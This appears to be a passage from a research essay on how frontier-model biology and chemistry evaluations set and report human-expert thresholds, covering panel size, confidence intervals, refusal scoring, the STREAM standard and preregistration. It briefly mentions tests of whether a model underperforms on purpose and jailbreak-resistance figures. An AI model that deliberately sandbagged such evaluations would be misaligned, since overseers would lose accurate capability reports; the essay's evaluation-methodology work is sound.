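The order of the groups is believable, but the numbers are based on very little data. Most groups have two to four scores. The top performers' level comes from two scores, one by the best player on a geolocation test and one by a mathematician with three Olympiad gold medals. One of the domain experts' scores is only an estimate by a benchmark's creators. The interval for the 2027 date, May 2027 to March 2028, does not include the uncertainty in the human level.

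The ranking also depends on removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense tests that are easy for people and were hard for AI. When the Lab kept them in, average people ranked above domain experts. Average people had taken many of those tests, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests, so the model's ability estimates reflected which tests each group had taken. After the Lab filled in perfect scores for experts on tests where average people scored above 90%, most expert groups moved back above average people.

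This makes the scale useful as a rough picture of progress, but much too uncertain for setting a line on a biology test. Its data also give reason for caution about panels, because two groups of PhD-level experts scored 81.2% and 69.7% on the same test, GPQA-Diamond.

### Very small fields

Some specialties may not have 59 people, let alone 59 willing to take a test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) used 12 technical experts in chemical weapons, 12 in biological, 11 in radiological and 11 in nuclear. The radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, so the four panels had far fewer than 46 different members. If large panels were required, AI models might never be compared with human experts on the rarest and perhaps most dangerous skills.

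One reply is that a small field needs a smaller panel. If a developer tests everyone in it, no sampling error remains, only question noise. Testing part of the field helps too, as long as the developer picks the people at random. Here is what it can say with 95% confidence when a model beats all twelve experts on a panel:

| People in the field | Number the model outscores | Share |
|---|---|---|
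| 15 | at least 14 | 93% |
| 20 | at least 18 | 90% |
| 30 | at least 25 | 83% |
| Very many | – | 78% |

It is also possible to list everyone in a field of 20 people, which can't be done for virologists in general. But if eight of the 20 decline to take part, the other twelve aren't a random sample, and the calculation no longer holds. The claim also covers only the people working in the field now. If the developer wants to know about anyone who might acquire the skill, even all 20 are a sample.

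Developers could also pool their panels. OpenAI and Anthropic already share SecureBio's 36 virologists, which saves money but doesn't make the line more precise. Pooling improves precision only if each developer adds new people. If the developers recruit separately, their recruiting biases also partly cancel.

If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points within a panel, and differences in how developers recruit add a standard deviation of 4 points between panels, one panel of 48 has a standard error of √(12²/48 + 4²), or 4.4 points. The average of four separate panels of 12 has a standard error of √(12²/48 + 4²/4), or 2.6 points. The gap between the two GPQA groups suggests that 4 points isn't too high.

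Pooling works only if the panels get the same questions, time limits, tools and grading. It also requires an agreed definition of an expert, but Liu and colleagues say there isn't one. The checklist from Wei and colleagues could at least give developers a common way to record what they did. For dangerous specialties, competitors would also have to share sensitive questions, so an outside body like SecureBio seems better placed to hold the pooled data than any one company.

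The last option is to report a count instead of a percentile. With nine experts, a model's percentile can only move in steps of 11 points, so "90th percentile" on ABC-Bench's robot task means little more than that the model beat eight of nine people. The count is a more honest way to report the result, and a developer can add who those people were. A safety committee can use a claim such as "It outscored all eleven nuclear specialists, who had these qualifications", even though it supports no definite conclusion about the rest of the profession. This is probably the best claim available when a field has too few experts to sample and they are too reluctant for all of them to be tested.

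## What must a report show for a reader to see that a crossing is within the noise?

A reader can check whether a crossing is within the noise if the report gives each expert's score, the number of questions behind it, the rule that turned the scores into a line, and the model's score with refusals counted both ways. With this information, the reader can work out how uncertain the line, the model's score and the gap between them are. The reader also needs to know whether the developer chose the rule before seeing the model's results.

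A developer that has tested its own panel already holds all of this, but recent system cards publish only part of it.

### What the standards require

The most detailed standard for biology and chemistry tests is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which its authors revised after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria. A card earns one point for meeting a criterion in full and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. Three criteria concern human experts:

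| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Number of experts and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A summary, such as the mean | An interval, a reason for choosing that summary, and any differences between the experts' test and the model's |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, and the time experts actually spent |

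STREAM is stricter about reporting an interval for the model's score than for the experts' score. A card that gives no interval for the model earns nothing on that criterion, but one that gives no interval for the experts can still earn half a point. With a panel of a dozen people, the experts' score is often the less certain of the two, so the opposite weighting would make more sense.

The information also has to be in the card itself. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives the experts' average on the virology test, 22.1%, but not the number of experts, and it refers readers to earlier cards for details of the test. This doesn't meet STREAM's minimum for describing the panel.

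A card could get full marks under STREAM and still leave a reader unsure about a crossing, because STREAM doesn't require individual expert scores or an interval for the difference between model and line. In one of STREAM's sample texts, an invented model scores 47.3%, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. In another, fifteen invented experts average 62%, with an interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. If both came from the same test, the gap would be 14.7 points, and combining the two errors as before gives a margin of √(5.2² + 10.3²), or 11.5 points. The interval for the gap would then be about 3 to 26 points, which puts the model clearly below the average expert. The two original intervals overlap slightly, though, so a reader who checked only for overlap might call the result inconclusive.

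For tests with no human scores, such as OpenAI's Critical tests, STREAM requires the developer to explain why they are missing and how it found another point of comparison. STREAM's sample text describes the backgrounds of eight biosecurity experts and how they agreed on score ranges over three rounds of a Delphi process, in which experts repeat a survey after seeing the group's answers. OpenAI gives much less detail about its own lines: "rounds of internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts".

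The checklist by Wei and colleagues also covers how to design a study of human performance, and they recommend using a power calculation to choose the panel's size. Outside testers have a standard for transparent independent assessments, AEF-1, and SecureBio included a review against it in its full technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the cards contain

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three model cards from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them scored the card separately before the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

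All three cards included a version of SecureBio's virology test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no human scores. OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores without intervals. So a reader can't tell from any of the cards whether the model's lead over the experts was larger than the noise.

When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They point out that the chart made Gemini look better against the experts than it was, because the virology experts had to find every true statement while Gemini had only to pick one answer.

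The test format can also hide differences between models. On the single-answer version, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59%. On the harder version, SecureBio measured 35% for o1 and 44% for o3. A reader who saw only the single-answer scores would have concluded that o3, the newer model, was no better.

The next table covers two cards from September 2026 and Google's June 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's practice may have changed since then. "Not given" means the item appears in neither the text nor the captions.

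| Item | OpenAI, TroubleshootingBench | Anthropic, virology | Anthropic, RNA task | Google, virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel size | 12 | not given | 57 | no human scores |
| Each expert's score | not given | not given | not given | – |
| Interval on the line | not given | not given | not given | – |
| Interval on the model | not given | 95% bootstrap | not given, but most runs plotted | yes |
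| Reason for the line | not given | not given | for the measures, not the percentile | – |
| Line fixed before testing this model | yes, unchanged since August 2025 | not given | yes, kept from earlier cards | – |

None of the lines has an interval. OpenAI seems to have the statistical skill to add them, and could do so for biology in an afternoon. Elsewhere in the Astra card, it gives 95% Wilson intervals for tests of whether the model can underperform on purpose, and 95% intervals for the model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals).

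Anthropic does better at showing variation in the model's scores. Its virology chart has a bootstrap interval, although the company doesn't explain in the caption whether it resampled questions, attempts or both. Resampling only the attempts would make the interval too narrow. On the RNA task, Anthropic plots most of the model's runs as separate points but shows human performance as grey shading. Plotting the 57 people as points too would let readers see how many are close to the line.

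Reports also rarely give a reason for choosing a line. OpenAI gives one for the retired DNA design test. Models had to beat Ledidi, a free and fairly simple program, so OpenAI thought that only a high win rate would signal a real change in what people could do. Stating the reason gives readers an argument they can dispute, which a bare "80th percentile" does not.

### A chart with every expert on it

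Showing the model's score as a bar and the experts' as a dashed line makes the expert line look exact. A better chart would plot each expert as a dot on a single scale from 0% to 100%, with larger dots for experts who answered more questions. Below the dots, it would mark the median, the 80th percentile and the best expert, each with its interval. It would also show the model's score twice, once counting refusals as failures and once counting them as successes, again with intervals.

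OpenAI hasn't published the twelve scores for TroubleshootingBench, so here is an invented panel with the same line:

14, 17, 20, 22, 25, 27, 29, 31, 34, 37, 42 and 52%.

By a common convention, its 80th percentile is 36.4%. The standard deviation is 10.9 points, close to the estimate for the virology panel. Compared with this panel, Astra's real scores of 48.44% and 63.46% would give these verdicts:

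| Line | Position (95% interval) | Astra's lead, refusals as failures | Astra's lead, refusals as successes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 28% (20 to 37) | +20 (+9 to +32) | +35 (+24 to +46) | above |
| 80th percentile | 36.4% (32 to 49) | +12 (−2 to +21) | +27 (+13 to +35) | inconclusive |
| Best expert | 52% (39 to 65) | −4 (−19 to +12) | +11 (−4 to +27) | inconclusive |

The table would need a note on how the developer calculated each interval. The median's interval uses only the ranks of the scores. The 80th percentile's interval assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, because the ranks of twelve scores alone give no useful upper limit. The best expert's interval allows only for luck on the 52 questions she answered, since that line refers to one particular person.

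The dots show that only three people are above the 80th-percentile line, which can't be seen in the table. If the best two hadn't taken part, the line would have been 31.6% instead of 36.4%. A reader who sees the three dots will suspect, without doing any calculation, that the line depends heavily on who took part.

A developer that shows three lines could emphasise whichever verdict it likes best. The chart should therefore mark one line as the basis for the decision, and the developer should have named that line before the test.

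### Rewriting a sentence

OpenAI reports the ProtocolQA result in one sentence: "Astra scored below this threshold, scoring 41.36% (refusal-adjusted score: 45.37%)." With the intervals calculated earlier, it could have written:

Astra answered 41% of the 108 questions correctly, or 45% if its refusals count as successes. From a panel of 19, we estimate that the 80th percentile score among PhD scientists with over a year of laboratory experience is 54% (95% interval 47% to 64%, assuming scores follow a bell curve). If refusals count as failures, Astra is 13 points below this line (interval 26 to 1 below). If they count as successes, it is 9 points below (interval 22 below to 3 above). The second interval includes the line, so we can't tell from this test whether Astra has reached it.

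The new version is longer, and it changes the verdict from "below" to "inconclusive". OpenAI could calculate a better interval for the line from the 19 scores after confirming that the 54% is an 80th percentile.

A developer can report a clear result more briefly. For the virology test, it would be enough to write that Astra scored about 25 points above the line when refusals count as failures, with an interval of roughly 17 to 31 points, and that counting refusals as successes only increases the lead. The developer should still give the interval, because readers would be right to distrust a developer that mentioned uncertainty only for models it wanted to release.

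### Choosing before testing

Suppose the developer in the invented example must decide whether Astra beat the best expert, who scored 52%. Astra refused about 15% of the TroubleshootingBench questions. Its score is 48% if refusals count as failures, about 57% if the developer leaves them out, and 63% if they count as successes. If the developer compares scores without intervals, Astra loses to the best expert under the first rule and wins under the other two. Each rule is defensible, so a team that chooses one after seeing the scores can get either verdict without doing anything it considers dishonest.

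Published scores for one model can differ for this reason. The Astra card lists virology scores of 55.78% and 63.11% from OpenAI and 57.8% from SecureBio. SecureBio's score excludes refused questions and comes from a pre-release version of the model.

The developer should choose the statistic, such as the 80th percentile, before the experts take the test, so that it can't calculate several and keep the one that gives a convenient number. Before testing the model, it should fix the resulting line, how it will treat refusals, the number of runs and the confidence level. It should also state in advance what it will do if the model is above the line, below it or too close to tell.

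For full credit under STREAM, a developer has to disclose in its card whether it set the score ranges before or after running the test, and whether it registered its interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting AI evaluations, has a similar item, a plan for analysis and reporting that the developer writes once the test exists but before using it. It also includes readiness checks that outsiders can verify and a pilot to calibrate the baselines.

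Registration matters most for the final decision. To meet STREAM's minimum, a card must describe evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues found no concretely specified conditions of this kind in any of the three 2025 cards. OpenAI partly addresses this in the Astra card by writing that further laboratory studies might overturn the High rating, but it doesn't specify what result would do so. Mowshowitz complained of the same omission in Anthropic's biology decision for Mythos 5.2.

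### When the rules have to change

Plans for interpreting results have to change as tests become less informative and developers learn more. STREAM allows a developer to change its interpretation after registering it, if the model card acknowledges the change.

Anthropic's RNA task is a good example of how to do this. As well as the median design score, Anthropic has added a measure of how well a model ranks the top 5% of sequences. But it still applies its two lines to the old measures and uses the new ones only for qualitative comparison.

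One of its reasons is fairness to the human participants, whose incentives matched the old measures. Someone who expects credit for her best design may include several risky ones, since a failure won't count against her. Judging her afterwards by her median design would understate her ability and set the line too low.

Anthropic also changed the software behind its virology test and disclosed the effect:

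| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |

The two models swapped places. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and with the line at 22.1% they couldn't affect the verdict. But a change of three or four points in either direction would matter for a model close to a line, so it's useful to have both scores.

The Astra card opens with a dated change log, where OpenAI recorded, for example, that it had corrected Astra's scores on a medical test after finding a misconfiguration. OpenAI could also use this log to report changes to a line, giving the old rule, the new rule, the reason for the change and the verdict under each rule. The entry for the rise in the virology line could be one sentence, because Astra is above both the old line and the new one.

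Retiring a test can also change a verdict. OpenAI is considering dropping the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may be saturated. If refusals count as successes, Astra crossed the line on both, so dropping them would change its result in the High category from three crossings out of four to one out of two, with no change in the model. Saturation is a legitimate reason to drop a test, but OpenAI should define it in advance and report the old tests alongside their replacements for at least one more model. It did report two Critical tests alongside their replacements, and it explained that it had been working on replacing them before it began testing Astra.

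### Secrecy, privacy and time

Developers have good reason to withhold parts of a biology test, because the questions, or a description of how the testers got the best answers out of the model, could teach someone something dangerous. Twelve percentages and a confidence interval don't carry that risk. STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms this in the card.

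Privacy is a more serious problem on a small panel. Colleagues may know who took part, and an expert who scored 14% might not want them to guess which dot is hers. The developer can ask for consent before the test, publish the scores without names or specialities, and round them. Rounding the invented panel's scores to the nearest five points moves the 80th percentile from 36.4% to 35% and the standard deviation from 10.9 to 10.5. Both changes are very small compared with the existing uncertainty.

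If even rounded scores would identify people, the developer can publish the number of experts, the mean and the standard deviation. Readers can use these to calculate an interval based on a bell curve, but they can't see clusters like those on the Fragment Design task. Reporting scores by speciality would reveal such clusters, but it is riskier for privacy because a group might contain only three people. In that case, an outside body could hold the individual scores, check the line and state in the card whether the panel seems to contain distinct groups.

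Reporting takes little work compared with recruiting experts, so effort is a weak reason not to do it. In STREAM's sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and the paper provides a three-page template. Developers also need to calculate the interval for a line only once per panel, however many models they compare with it.

Outside testers can report in the short time before a release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It could do this partly because the expert scores already existed. If a developer prepares the chart and the wording in advance, it only has to add the model's results.

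### What to do with "inconclusive"

A developer might use an inconclusive result as an excuse to release the model with weaker safeguards, announcing that the data don't show a crossing and promising more research. The report can make this harder by stating next to the verdict what the developer will do and by when, so that readers can check whether it did. For example, the verdict could read "Inconclusive. We will keep High safeguards until we have tested the model on 200 more questions, by 1 March."

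Anthropic's treatment of CB-1, its lower capability threshold, shows that a company can admit uncertainty and still act. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, but it still applies the safeguards for that level to Mythos 5.1, including classifiers that check conversations in real time and security controls against theft of the model. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but restricted access to some of the model's biology capabilities anyway.

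The promised research also has to address the main source of the uncertainty. On ProtocolQA, recruiting another 19 scientists wouldn't be enough to place Astra clearly below a line of 54% when refusals count as successes, because the interval for the model's score already reaches 54.8%. OpenAI would also need more questions. If it reported intervals for both the line and the model's score in each card, readers could see whether it was collecting data that could settle the matter.
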